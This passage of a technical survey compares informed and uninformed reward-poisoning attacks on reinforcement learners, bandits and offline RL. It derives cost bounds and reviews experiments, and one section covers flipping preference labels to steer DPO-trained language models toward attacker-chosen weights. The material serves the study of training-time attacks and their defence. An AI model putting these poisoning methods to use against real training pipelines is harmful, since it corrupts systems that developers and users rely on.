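2. Whenever the learner moves right, the attacker lowers the reward just enough for that action's entry to fall below the entry for moving left. If the learner moves left, the attacker raises the reward if necessary, so that this action comes out on top.
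3. Once the learner reaches the wall, the attacker makes bumping into it the top-ranked action there.
4. The attacker then turns to the next cell, where the learner should move right. The temporary policy keeps the lesson from the leftmost cell and still sends the learner left from the cells nearer the start. The attacker continues in this way until every cell is correct.

Suppose all entries are zero, the learning rate is 0.9, and the learner's first move is right, into the goal. The true reward is 0.9 after the move penalty. If the attacker subtracts 1 from this one reward, the learner records $0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.09$, so it now prefers moving left, which is still at zero.

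Teaching the farthest state first keeps earlier lessons from interfering with later ones. If the attacker instead began by teaching the learner to move right from the second cell, the learner could get past that cell to the wall only by a random move.

For $k$ target states and episodes of at most $H$ steps, the theorem bounds the expected number of rounds by

$$\frac{k\,SAH}{1-\epsilon}+\frac{A}{1-\epsilon}\left(\frac{A}{\epsilon}\right)^{k}D_\epsilon$$

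where $D_\epsilon$ is the time needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, when the learner follows the best route apart from its random moves. In grid worlds with episodes of moderate length, the bound is polynomial in the number of states if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

The row of cells doesn't meet this condition, since every cell except the goal is a target state. With two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound contains $20^k$, so it grows as fast as the wait for the fixed attack. The bound allows for any order of target states and ignores the benefit of starting with the farthest. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the advantage of adapting in this example. The learner's route is a better argument for it, because the learner makes one trip to the wall and one trip back, and learns the target actions on the way.

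### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a learner with $\epsilon=0.1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.9, counting wrong rounds out of 100,000 and averaging over 1,000 runs. They also used TD3 to search for better attacks of both kinds. On the row of five cells, the results included:

| Attack | Cap on each change | Rounds with a wrong table |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, built by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
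| Adaptive, built by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved with TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The first figure is close to the 8,040 steps the learner needs to reach the wall by chance. The largest part of the second figure is probably the time the learner spends at the wall after learning to stay there. It can leave only by a random move, which takes about 20 rounds on average, or when the episode ends.

The difference in caps explains little of the gap, because a higher cap helped the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. A lower cap made the adaptive attacks much less effective. At a cap of 0.1 they did no better than the non-adaptive attacks, so seeing the table didn't help an attacker who could make only small changes. All the attacks still worked at 0.1, so exceeding the threshold of 0.132 is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to work.

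In rows of 3 to 12 cells with a cap of 2, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack that TD3 found rose roughly exponentially with length, while the cost of both adaptive attacks rose linearly. This is good evidence of a large difference, although a better search might have found a faster non-adaptive attack.

TD3 had trouble finding good attacks from scratch, even with access to the table. In two rows and a 10-by-10 grid, it never taught the learner all the target actions, probably because it didn't come across the remote states. Starting TD3 from the hand-built attack solved that problem and, for one target policy on the grid, cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

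Zhang and colleagues also attacked a DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. The attacker wanted to ruin the DQN's performance and could see the network's last layer, the only part still learning. The attack that TD3 found ruined performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward.

### Why the earlier gap was small

These results don't contradict the near-matching bounds for U2, because the two papers count different things. Before the learner in the example reaches the wall by chance, it takes the target action on 95% of its steps, so U2's measure would count about 400 deviations over those 8,040 steps. Zhang and colleagues count all 8,040, because the table is still wrong in a cell that the learner hasn't reached. The delay would matter little to an attacker who cares only about the learner's actions.

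The example also violates Rakhsha and colleagues' assumption that every policy sometimes visits every state, because a learner that always moves right never visits the leftmost cell. The small gap between U2 and its benchmark therefore comes from environments without such unvisited states, and adapting helps most when those states exist.

The hand-built non-adaptive attack would also look poor by total change, in its case because it alters the rewards of target actions. With a cap of 0.2, it adds about 0.105 every time the learner reaches the goal, for as long as training lasts. The adaptive attack intervenes only when an update would rank a wrong action highest. With a cap of 1, its 30 wrong rounds can change rewards by at most about 30 in total.

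The attack's success also depends on the learner's learning rate and how it explores. At a learning rate of 0.9, a reward change of 1 moves an entry by 0.9. At 0.01, the same shift in a single update would take a change of 90, so the attacker would need either a much higher cap or many more visits. $\epsilon$-greedy learners also explore badly. A learner that seeks out unfamiliar states, such as UCB-H, would probably find the wall without the attacker leading it there.

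Even full knowledge of the learner doesn't always make an attack fast. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, studied a teacher who reads the Q-table and can set any reward. In their worst case, the learner has to pass through $D$ states in a row before it reaches the ones that the teacher wants to change. One random action or one unlucky transition sends it to a dead end until the next episode. If each transition succeeds with probability $p$, the time needed grows like

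$$\left(\frac{1}{p\,(1-\epsilon)}\right)^{D}$$

and they prove that no teacher of this kind can avoid this growth. With $D=10$, $p=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a single visit takes about 2,900 episodes on average. The teacher can make the learner prefer the right route but can't stop it from exploring or change the odds of a transition.

### Attack as a control problem

In the TD3 searches, the attack is modelled as an MDP one level above the learner's. The state includes the learner's situation and whole Q-table, the action is the change to the reward, and the transitions include the learner's next update. An attacker who knows the environment and the update rule can simulate this MDP and practise in it before the real attack.

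*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version, called a meta-MDP. The attacker can change the state or the victim's observation, action or reward, and can earn a point whenever the victim takes the target action. The best attack is then the optimal policy of the meta-MDP. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can calculate this attack, and one who knows neither can learn it by trial and error. The computing time and the number of trials both grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

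This result for black-box attackers has little bearing on reward poisoning. The main theorems assume that the victim follows a fixed policy, so changing its rewards can't change what it does. An extension covers victims with a finite memory by adding that memory to the state. The size of the problem is then polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's response to every possible history. For a learner with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, there are eight possible records per step, so the table would need about $2\times10^{90}$ entries to cover histories of 100 steps.

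A Q-table summarises such a history in four numbers, which makes the problem far more manageable, though the numbers are continuous. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) study games where an opponent uses its knowledge of the Q-learning algorithm to exploit it. They handle the continuous values by rounding them to a grid.

An attacker that learns by trial and error also needs victims to practise on. In the episodic version, McMahan and colleagues give the attacker a new victim with the same policy in every episode. If the victim learns, this requires fresh copies of it, much like the sequence of learners that U2 needs, so an attacker with one learner and no simulator cannot practise.

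### Working out the state from outside

An attacker who knows a plain Q-learner's algorithm and settings can work out its Q-table without reading it. The table depends only on its starting values and on the states, actions and poisoned rewards since then. The attacker in the theory sees all of these and chooses the rewards, so knowing the learning rule is enough for it to keep an exact copy of the table.

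Deep learners are harder to copy because they start with random weights and often train on random samples of past experience. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker trains an approximate copy of the learner on the same observations and designs each attack against the copy, hoping it will also work on the original. The attacker still has to know which algorithm the learner uses.

An attacker without a cap might need less knowledge than this. The steering attack uses the table to find the smallest change that reverses a ranking, but a much larger penalty would also reverse it. The attacker could tell whether the penalty had worked by watching the learner's choices on later visits. It would still need a map of the environment to know where to lead the learner.

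The closest thing to a fully black-box adaptive attack changes the environment's transitions instead of its rewards. In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) trained a neural network to compress the learner's recent states and actions into a short code. One part of the network uses the code to predict the learner's next action, and another uses it to predict the environment's next state. The attacker compares this code with the code for the target behaviour to decide what to change.

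In a simulated mountain landscape, where the attacker could alter the height of the ground, this attack succeeded about as often as a white-box attack that knew the environment. Training it took about 20% longer (83,066 seconds instead of 69,537). In a spacecraft-landing simulation, the attacker controlled the wind and tried to make the craft hover beside the landing pad. Two rounds of interference were enough against DQN and three against another common algorithm, PPO. Attacks trained on one algorithm also worked on others, although they needed ten rounds against the simplest learner. But the attacker, which began without inside knowledge, had gained plenty of experience before it met the real victim by practising on a stand-in learner that started afresh many times in the same environment.

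*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), a paper on steering players in games, takes a more formal approach. It considers a mediator that doesn't know how the agents learn but has a set of candidate update rules that includes the true one. The mediator bases its extra rewards on the whole history of play, which contains evidence about the true rule. Unlike a black-box attacker, the mediator knows the game in advance.

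*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that seeing a learner's whole strategy can help more than seeing only its moves. It studies a mediator who steers no-regret players to a chosen equilibrium with payments whose average shrinks to zero. Payments below a fixed limit are enough if the mediator sees each player's full strategy, including choices at points the game never reached. If it sees only the moves played, the largest payment must in general grow with the number of rounds. The average payment also shrinks more slowly at the known rates. Ignoring constants, after 100 million rounds it is about 0.1 when the mediator sees only moves, compared with 0.01 when it sees full strategies. The proof doesn't carry over directly to reward poisoning, because a poisoner can also subtract from rewards, while the mediator can only add to them.

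## Deep reinforcement learning: what experiments show

In a small MDP, an attacker who knows the environment can calculate the smallest penalties that work, so researchers can compare a black-box attack with that minimum. They have no such benchmark when the agent uses neural networks.

A simulated robot's state consists of continuous numbers such as joint angles and speeds, so the learner almost never sees exactly the same state twice, and U2 has no repeat visits to count. The formula for $\Delta^*$ is also undefined, because it divides by the share of time the learner spends in a state, which is zero for any exact state. Standard deep learners also lack a no-regret guarantee, so there is no proven limit on how often they deviate.

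Even an attacker with full knowledge can't calculate the best attack. Sun and colleagues formulate it as an optimisation over all the remaining training, but each change to the rewards alters the data that the learner collects later, so they look only one update ahead. They prove that this attack stays within the attacker's limits, but it may not be the best one. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presents attacks that are efficient rather than optimal for the same reason.

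Experiments compare black-box attacks with random tampering or with white-box attacks that may not be the best possible. The best white-box attack is at least as good as any black-box attack, because an informed attacker can ignore what it knows and run the black-box attack. So if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, that white-box attack was not the best possible and is a poor benchmark.

### Reading the learner's weights

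Sun and colleagues made an early comparison of attackers with different knowledge. Their attack, VA2C-P, targets learners that update their policy after each batch of experience, and it may poison only a limited number of batches. For each batch, the attacker simulates the learner's next update and adjusts the rewards to make the new policy as bad as possible, or as close as possible to the target policy. The attacker then compares this policy with the one the original rewards would produce, and uses the poisoned batch only if the difference is large relative to the differences for earlier batches.

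Neither attacker knows anything about the environment at the start. The white-box attacker copies the learner's network weights before each simulated update. The attacker labelled black-box uses the approximate copy described earlier, which it can train only because it knows the learner's algorithm. Both attackers therefore know something about the learner, and the comparison measures only the benefit of reading the weights.

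Sun and colleagues report that their attack still worked without access to the learner's weights but did worse, though they don't quantify the difference. In their other experiments, random changes to the rewards often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. Beating a random attacker is therefore weak evidence that a black-box attack is close to the best possible.

### A penalty that grows with distance

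Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use neither kind of knowledge. Their attack adapts the fixed penalty to continuous actions:

$$r'_t=r_t-\Delta\,d\big(a_t,\pi^\dagger(s_t)\big)$$

The distance $d$ between the learner's action and the target action is 0 when they match and 1 when they are as far apart as the action range allows. If a motor accepts any force from −1 to 1 and the target is 0.2, a force of 0.6 is at distance 0.2. With $\Delta=50$, the attacker subtracts 10 from the reward. When actions are discrete, the attacker subtracts the full $\Delta$ for any action other than the target. The attacker doesn't need to estimate anything or store past data.

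The theory, which Xu and Singh set out in their 2023 version, replaces the no-regret guarantee with an assumption about "efficient" learners. In some set of environments, such a learner's actions are within an average distance $\delta$ of the optimal ones over $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-p$. If the poisoned environment is in this set and the target policy is the best one there, the learner's average distance from the target is at most $\delta+p$, and the total change to the rewards is at most

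$$(\delta+p)\,\Delta\,T$$

For $\delta+p=0.1$, $\Delta=50$ and 600,000 steps, the bound is 3 million, or 5 per step. It is linear in $T$ because the assumption doesn't require $\delta$ to shrink as training gets longer, so it is much weaker than the $\sqrt T$ bounds for small MDPs.

Xu and Singh assume that learners can cope with the poisoned environment. Whether the target policy is the best one there depends on $\Delta$. Let $D(\pi,\pi^\dagger)$ be the total distance from the target that a policy $\pi$ is expected to accumulate in an episode. The attack lowers the value of $\pi$ by $\Delta D$ and leaves the target policy's value unchanged, so it needs

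$$\Delta>\frac{V^{\pi}-V^{\pi^\dagger}}{D(\pi,\pi^\dagger)}\quad\text{for every other policy }\pi$$

Suppose a rival policy earns 3,000 more than the target in an episode of 1,000 steps. If its actions are an average distance of 0.5 from the target's, $D$ is 500 and $\Delta$ has to exceed 6. If they differ by that distance on only ten steps and match on the rest, $D$ is 5 and $\Delta$ has to exceed 600. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can't tell which case applies.

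Xu and Singh's attack is optimal only among attacks that replace the environment's rewards with another fixed set and change each reward by at most $\Delta d$. Of these, it gives the target policy the largest lead over the next-best policy, because it lowers every other policy's value as far as this limit allows. Knowing the environment wouldn't increase this lead for a given $\Delta$, but it would help the attacker find the smallest $\Delta$ that works, or use smaller penalties in states where those are enough. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the learner during training.

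### What the attack achieved

The main experiments in the 2023 version use MountainCar and the running robot Half-Cheetah. Further tests cover four other tasks and several learning algorithms. The target policies are random, mediocre or expert. The table gives the learner's average distance from the target in these further tests, without and with the attack:

| Task and learner | $\Delta$ | Target | Distance without / with attack | Average change per step |
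|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double DQN | 5 | Random | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0.10 |
| | | Expert | 0.33 / 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | Random | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.55 |
| | | Expert | 0.44 / 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | Random | 0.42 / 0.08 | 1.6 |
| | | Expert | 0.52 / 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | Random | 0.31 / 0.10 | 3.0 |
| | | Expert | 0.54 / 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack works, but the changes to the reward are not small. Xu and Singh's expert policies earn about 1 per step in CartPole, 3.6 in Hopper and 4.6 in Walker2d. When the attack's target was an expert policy, the average change was larger than these per-step rewards in all three tasks.

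Xu and Singh obtained the expert targets by training in the environment, which a strictly black-box attacker couldn't have done beforehand. The random targets need no such training, and the learner followed them more closely than it followed the expert targets.

When $\Delta$ was too small in the main experiments, the learner sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack. Raising $\Delta$ made the learner deviate less but increased the penalty for each deviation, so the total change could go up or down. An attacker who knew the best value of $\Delta$ in advance would therefore have an advantage.

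If the attacker ran out of budget partway through training, the learner often kept following the target policy for a long time. It rarely tried other actions, so it was slow to learn that the penalties had stopped.

Xu and Singh also compared their black-box attack with VA2C-P on one task, a simulated swimmer learning with PPO. The two attacks were about equally effective, and the black-box attack ran about 50 times faster. They call the comparison unfair to their attack, since VA2C-P uses inside knowledge of the learner and they had to adapt their attack to VA2C-P's constraints.

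However, the limits in this test were loose. VA2C-P could typically change rewards by 0.5 on every step, while Xu, Zeng and Singh put the difference between the best and worst swimmers at 0.12 per step. With that much freedom, two attacks of very different quality might both succeed. Xu, Zeng and Singh also found that their own black-box attack did better than VA2C-P, which suggests that VA2C-P falls well short of what an informed attacker could do.

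### When the attacker has to find out what is harmful

An attacker that only wants the learner to perform badly must first find out which behaviour is bad, whereas one with a target policy already knows what it wants the learner to do. Sun and colleagues expect finding bad behaviour to be harder without knowledge of the environment, and an experiment by Xu, Zeng and Singh supports this.

In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker picks a policy and penalises the learner for following it. In a maze, the learner then avoids one direction at every junction. If the way out passes through ten junctions, each with four directions of which only one is right, a randomly chosen policy blocks the exit about 94% of the time. In an open field, the learner would take another route.

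An attacker with an expert policy can forbid the right direction everywhere. The researchers therefore ran the attack with a random, a mediocre and an expert policy, and attacks using better policies usually did much more damage. This comparison directly varies how much the attacker knows about the environment, since a good policy can come only from someone who has trained in it. In Liu and Lai's attacks on actions, the attacker also had to find out which actions were bad.

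The experiment measures the damage done with a fixed budget, not the budget needed to reach a fixed outcome. In Hopper, with the SAC algorithm, an evasion attack that used a random policy and changed rewards on 2% of steps reduced the return of the best policy learned to 55. The same number of changes at random times left it at 3,492. With changes on only 0.5% of steps, the evasion attack left it at 3,335. Knowing which actions matter could therefore add a lot of damage at the smaller budget, but hardly any at the larger one.

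The researchers also used some knowledge of each task to set the size of the changes, whereas a real attacker would have to guess it. Based partly on policies they had trained, they chose a cap above the difference in average reward between the best and worst policies. In Hopper, the cap was 25, about six times that difference.

### Poisoning stored data

An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) give the attacker the whole dataset but no information about the learning algorithm. The attacker trains its own good and bad policies on the data, then changes the rewards to make the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good.

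Before changing anything, the attacker has all the data about the environment that the learner will get. The attack is "black-box" only in that the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm.

The researchers tested six combinations of dataset and learner. On the benchmark's normalised scale, the learners' scores added up to:

| Training data | Total score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 488.4 |
| 30% of rewards inverted at random | 414.3 |
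| Policy contrast attack | 331.4 |
| All rewards inverted | 99.3 |

The policy contrast attack had the same budget as the random inversion and did about 40% as much damage as full inversion. Full inversion uses a much larger budget and no extra knowledge, so it isn't a white-box benchmark. On two of the six combinations, simpler attacks built around random policies did more damage than the policy contrast attack.

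The attacker and the learner always used different algorithms, so the attacker had no inside information. Running the same attack with matching algorithms would have shown whether knowing the learner's algorithm helps the attacker.

Li and colleagues handle unknown transitions differently. Their attacker changes both the rewards and the next states the learner sees, and gradually improves the attack using the transitions that occur during training. The attacker needs to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. They demonstrated the method in a maze, but it still keeps separate numbers for every state and action, so it doesn't solve the problem of states that can't be listed.

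### Preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences instead of numerical rewards. A person compares two answers and marks the better one. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the model learns from these comparisons without a separate reward model. An attacker can poison the data by reversing some of the labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only how to weight them. Reversing label $i$ then shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector $v_i$, whatever the current weights are. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the original training loss at the attacker's target weights. To make training end exactly there, the attacker has to find labels whose shifts cancel it:

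$$\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^\dagger$$

where $F$ is the set of reversed labels. Each shift has a length of at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a DPO setting, so the attacker must reverse at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ labels. If $\beta=0.1$ and $g^\dagger$ has length 20, that is at least 100. Deciding whether any set of labels works is NP-hard in general, and for some targets none does.

The attacker in this analysis must know every comparison and label, the features, the training loss and its settings, and the reference model that training starts from. With a full neural network, the shifts generally also depend on the current weights.

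Yang and colleagues define the problem for this informed attacker, but one of their results also indicates how a lack of knowledge could weaken the attack. If the shifts leave part of $g^\dagger$ uncancelled, the distance between the learned weights and the target is at most the length of that remainder divided by $m$, a constant that measures how sharply the training loss curves. If an attacker reverses 100 labels and estimates each shift with an error of up to 0.01, these errors could add as much as 1 to the length of the remainder, on top of any error in $g^\dagger$.

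Reversing extra labels wouldn't make up for this, because the shifts have to add up to one particular vector and extra ones can overshoot it. An uninformed attacker also can't use a single very large penalty, the strategy that worked so well with unbounded rewards. A less exact goal, such as getting the model to prefer one answer to another, would leave more room for error.

### How to measure the gap

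A useful experiment would train a neural network (a DQN, for example) in an environment small enough to calculate $\Delta^*$, such as a grid world. Four attackers would try to teach the same learner the same target policy: one with both kinds of knowledge, one with only environment knowledge, one with only learner knowledge, and one with neither. Researchers would compare the total change each attacker must make to the rewards before the learner takes the target action on, say, 95% of steps.

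The uninformed attacker would have to choose $\Delta$ before training starts, using only a stated range of possible rewards. Any practice run in the environment, including one that produces an expert target policy, would count as environment knowledge. The informed attackers could use the black-box attack whenever it needed less poisoning, so that a weak white-box attack wouldn't make the gap look smaller than it is.

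In Hopper or Walker2d, researchers would have to search for good informed attacks, as Zhang and colleagues did with TD3 on small grids. If the search missed the best attack, the measured gap between informed and black-box attacks would be smaller than the true one. A sensible first step would be to run Xu and Singh's attack with many values of $\Delta$ and find the smallest total change that achieves the goal. Comparing this with the total for a $\Delta$ chosen blindly would show how much the attacker loses by not knowing the right penalty. The test would need to cover several learning algorithms, since the best $\Delta$ for TD3 may not be the best for PPO.

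## Why the gap is often small, and when it is not

The table compares the main pairs of attacks. The figures are upper bounds on the total change to the rewards, except in two rows that count something else. They show only how the total grows, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. $T$ is the number of rounds, steps or episodes, depending on the setting.

| Setting | What the white-box attacker knows | White-box cost | Black-box cost | Form of the gap | Main condition |
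|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, UCB learner | Average rewards, algorithm, $T$ | $K\sqrt{\log T}$ | $K\sqrt{\log T}$ (algorithm known) | At most a $\log\log T$ factor | Rewards can take any value |
| Bandit, unknown learner (ACE) | Average rewards | $\log T$ | $\log T$ | Constant factor | Regret stays logarithmic while rewards drift |
| Bandit, fake records before launch (number of records) | Average rewards, algorithm, $T$ | $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ | The same (algorithm and $T$ known) | Ratio tends to 1 | Target's average is close to the lowest reward |
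| MDP, $L$ learners in turn (U2) | Environment | $L\sqrt T$ | $L\sqrt T+T\log L$ | Added term | Many learners, and no state that a policy never visits |
| MDP, one learner | Environment | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\sqrt{\log T}$ factor | Rewards can take any value |
| MDP, bounded rewards, attacker also changes actions | Environment | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Same growth rate | Every target action earns something |
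| MDP, attacker changes only actions (number of actions) | Environment | $R/\Delta_{\min}$ | $HR_{\text{dyn}}/\Delta_{\min}$ plus a search term | Factor of $H$ and an added term | Every state has an action worse than the target |
| Linear bandit or linear MDP | Environment | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/4}$ factor | $\epsilon^*>0$, and a learner such as LinUCB or UCRL |

Where the fourth column says "algorithm known", the attacker lacks only environment knowledge, so the attack isn't black-box in the strict sense.

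### Where the extra cost comes from

Simple bookkeeping explains most of the table. Suppose an attacker who knows the environment changes the reward by $p_W$ on average at each deviation, and the learner deviates $D_W$ times. For an attacker who doesn't know it, call these figures $p_B$ and $D_B$, and let $G$ be the total of any further changes made to gather information. The two costs are $p_WD_W$ and $G+p_BD_B$, so the gap is

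$$G+(p_B-p_W)\,D_W+p_B\,(D_B-D_W)$$

If both attacks lead to the same number of deviations, $D$, the last term disappears:

$$\text{gap}=G+(p_B-p_W)\,D$$

The gap is then the cost of gathering information plus the excess penalty times the number of deviations. The ratio of black-box to white-box cost stays bounded over a long run if $p_B/p_W$ stays bounded and $G$ grows no faster than $D$.

In the three-step example of Rangi and colleagues' attack, an attacker who knows only the range of the average rewards has $G=0$ and a penalty of at most 6.1, compared with 0.7 for the informed attacker, so the gap over 10,000 deviations is at most 54,000. U2 has a small excess penalty, at most $m$, but a large $G$, because it replaces every reward of its exploring learners.

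When the attacker changes only actions, each change counts as 1, so there is no excess penalty and the whole gap comes from extra deviations. Extra deviations also account for most of the gap in linear bandits, where made-up rewards from the first stage stay in the learner's data.

### The learner collects the data

An attacker in the data pipeline sees each genuine reward before changing it, so it can learn about the environment while misleading the learner. This is why the attacks by Jun and colleagues and by Rangi and colleagues have $G=0$.

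U2 does spend something on gathering information, so it needs enough learners to spread that cost over.

Rarely visited states are a more serious problem. In the theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues, the guaranteed number of visits by each exploring learner to a state-action pair falls with the square of $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. The number of visits the attacker needs can rise with the fourth power of $1/\mu_{\min}$, so the limit on the number of exploring learners can grow with the sixth power.

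If one of the two states in the U2 example came up 5% of the time instead of 50%, with the other settings unchanged, the limit would rise from about 600,000 learners to about 1.4 billion. The informed attacker's penalty in that state would rise only from 0.7 to 1.6. The limit is still very loose, so the increase shows how sensitive the guarantee is to how often a state comes up, but doesn't predict how many learners U2 would use.

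The learner's data may also lack the information the attacker needs. An attacker who changes only actions has to find the worst action, but the learner is looking for the best one.

### Excess penalties apply only to deviations

A penalty nine times larger than necessary can add little to the total attack, because the attacker applies it only when the learner deviates. Suppose the learner in the three-step example has a regret of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes and loses 0.1 with each deviation. It can then deviate at most $10\sqrt T$ times. Over a million episodes, an excess penalty of 5.4 adds at most 0.018 per step on average.

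Short training removes this advantage. Over 100 episodes, the same learner could deviate on 100 of its 300 steps, and the excess could reach 1.8 per step, more than any genuine reward in the example. The total is smaller than over longer training, but an attacker who cares about the average change per step would do much better knowing the environment.

The argument also fails for learners without a no-regret guarantee, which include most deep learners. A learner that picks one of two actions at random on 10% of its steps deviates on at least 5% of all steps, however bad the other action looks. Over the same three million steps, that is 150,000 deviations. The excess could reach 810,000 instead of 54,000, and it would keep growing in proportion to $T$.

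Even with a no-regret learner, the gap can be large when the attacker has to change the rewards of target actions. Any excess change then adds up on nearly every step, which is why the uninformed attacker in one of the bounded examples had to change the rewards by about 21 times as much as the informed one.

### Rough estimates are enough

An attacker doesn't have to know the smallest penalty that works. In an ordinary MDP with unbounded rewards, any penalty of at least $\Delta^*$ is enough, so better estimates only let the attacker use a smaller penalty.

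Bounded rewards limit how large the penalty can be. In the two-state example, if average rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the penalty can be anything from 0.7 to 1, so it can exceed the minimum by at most 0.3. In other environments, even the smallest penalty that would work is too large, and both attackers fail unless they also change target rewards or actions. A cap on the size of each change limits the penalty in a similar way.

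An uninformed attacker does worse when actions share features, because penalizing one action also changes the learner's estimates of others. Too large a penalty can then make the attack fail, as in the variation suggested by Wang and colleagues, so the attacker can't make up for a poor estimate of the target's reward by penalizing more. Any error in that estimate affects almost every later round, which is why the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

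### What "near-optimal" means

Papers on U2, UCB and fake records all use "near-optimal", but for different results. It can mean that the amounts of poisoning two attacks need grow at the same rate, that their constants are also similar, or that no other attack could do much better.

For U2, a small gap means only that the upper bound can be close to the one for a particular white-box attack when there are many learners. This doesn't rule out a much more efficient attack of either kind.

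Zuo's lower bound for UCB holds however much the attacker knows, so the attack's total corruption grows as slowly as possible, apart from a $\log\log T$ factor. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of roughly 36, so an informed attacker could conceivably need much less corruption.

In the fake-record setting, Zeng, Poon and colleagues match the constants as well. Suppose the attacker adds $n$ records to promote the target and $M$ to make its rivals look worse. If the target's average is close enough to the lowest possible reward, making UCB choose the target in every round after launch requires, to leading order,

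$$n^2M\ \ge\ (K-1)\log T\left(\frac{3\sigma T}{R}\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the width of the reward range. For a given total $n+M$, the left-hand side is largest when $n$ is twice $M$. If $Q$ stands for the right-hand side, the smallest total that satisfies the condition is therefore $3(Q/4)^{1/3}$. Their attack approaches this total as $T$ grows, and in their simulations the ratio between the two approached 1. Nothing in the lower-bound argument depends on the attacker not knowing the average rewards. So in this setting, knowing them saves only a vanishing share of the cost. But the result assumes that the attacker knows the learner uses UCB, and that there are only a few genuine records before launch.

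The lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ for Rangi and colleagues' combined attack on rewards and actions also applies to both informed and uninformed attackers. But the bound comes from one corruption-resistant algorithm, and an attacker who knows that the learner uses a more vulnerable algorithm might need far fewer changes.

These cases are exceptions. Most rows of the table compare two upper bounds, which don't measure the gap between the best possible attacks. In the three-step example, the bounds were about 7,000 and 61,000. If the best informed attack needs 7,000, the best uninformed one could need anything from 7,000 to 61,000. If the best informed attack needs only 100, the true ratio could be much larger than the ratio of the bounds.

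To prove that the gap is small, researchers need an upper bound for the uninformed attacker and a lower bound for the informed one. Zuo's results and those of Zeng, Poon and colleagues provide both. To prove that the gap is large, they need a lower bound for the uninformed attacker that an informed attacker can beat.

### The cost of ignorance alone

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* proves what looks like a lower bound of that second kind. If an attack doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm and has to work on every learner with regret of order $T^a$, where $\tfrac12 \le a < 1$, then in some bandit problem it must change the rewards by at least order $T^a$.

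The proof uses Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks arms at random and makes an arm less likely after a loss. With learning rate $\eta$, its expected number of pulls of an arm is at least

$$T\left(\pi_1-\eta\,\ell\right)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the arm's starting probability and $\ell$ is the expected total loss that the learner receives from pulling it. If a rival arm really has no losses, the attacker has to supply all of $\ell$. Keeping the learner away from that arm therefore takes a total change of nearly $\pi_1/\eta$. For two arms, a million rounds and $\eta=0.001$, this is 500.

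An attacker who knew everything about this learner would need just as much poisoning. The theorem therefore shows that the learner takes a lot of poisoning to mislead, but it doesn't measure what the attacker loses by not knowing the algorithm. The matching upper bound also requires the target's loss to stay a fixed distance below the maximum. Without that condition, the best upper bound in the paper is of order $T^{(1+a)/2}$. At $a=\tfrac12$ and a million rounds, the two rates are about 1,000 and 32,000 before constants, and the paper leaves open which is closer to the truth.

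There is a real gap between black-box and white-box attacks in combinatorial bandits, where the learner chooses a set of basic items in each round, such as ten products to display out of 40. There are about 850 million such sets, so an attack is impractical if the number of outcomes it must change grows with the number of sets. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires a successful attack to take time polynomial in the number of basic items, among other quantities. The paper defines attack cost as the number of item outcomes the attacker changes, regardless of the size of the changes.

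Anyone who knows the averages can check whether an attack will work. The attacker picks a target set, leaves the outcomes of its items alone and changes all others to 0. The attack works if the target set is then better than every other set. If no set that the attacker would accept passes this test, some competent learner chooses acceptable sets in at most half the rounds, whatever an attacker with a sublinear budget does.

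For example, suppose one target set earns $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the average outcomes of two items, and a rival set earns $3a$. Changing $a$ would take a lot of corruption, because the learner observes it every time it chooses the target. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, the target earns 0.7 and the rival 0.6, so the attack works. If a second target's two items had averages of 0.3 and 0.5, it would earn 0.8, but a rival earning three times the first average would earn 0.9, so the attack would fail. An attacker who would accept either target has to know the averages to choose the one for which the attack works.

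With two candidates, the attacker could probably watch the outcomes for a while before deciding. But Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a harder instance that attackers can exploit at polynomial cost if they know the averages in advance, but not otherwise. The obstacle is choosing between targets. If the attacker wants one particular set, the same attack needs only a list of that set's items, not the averages.

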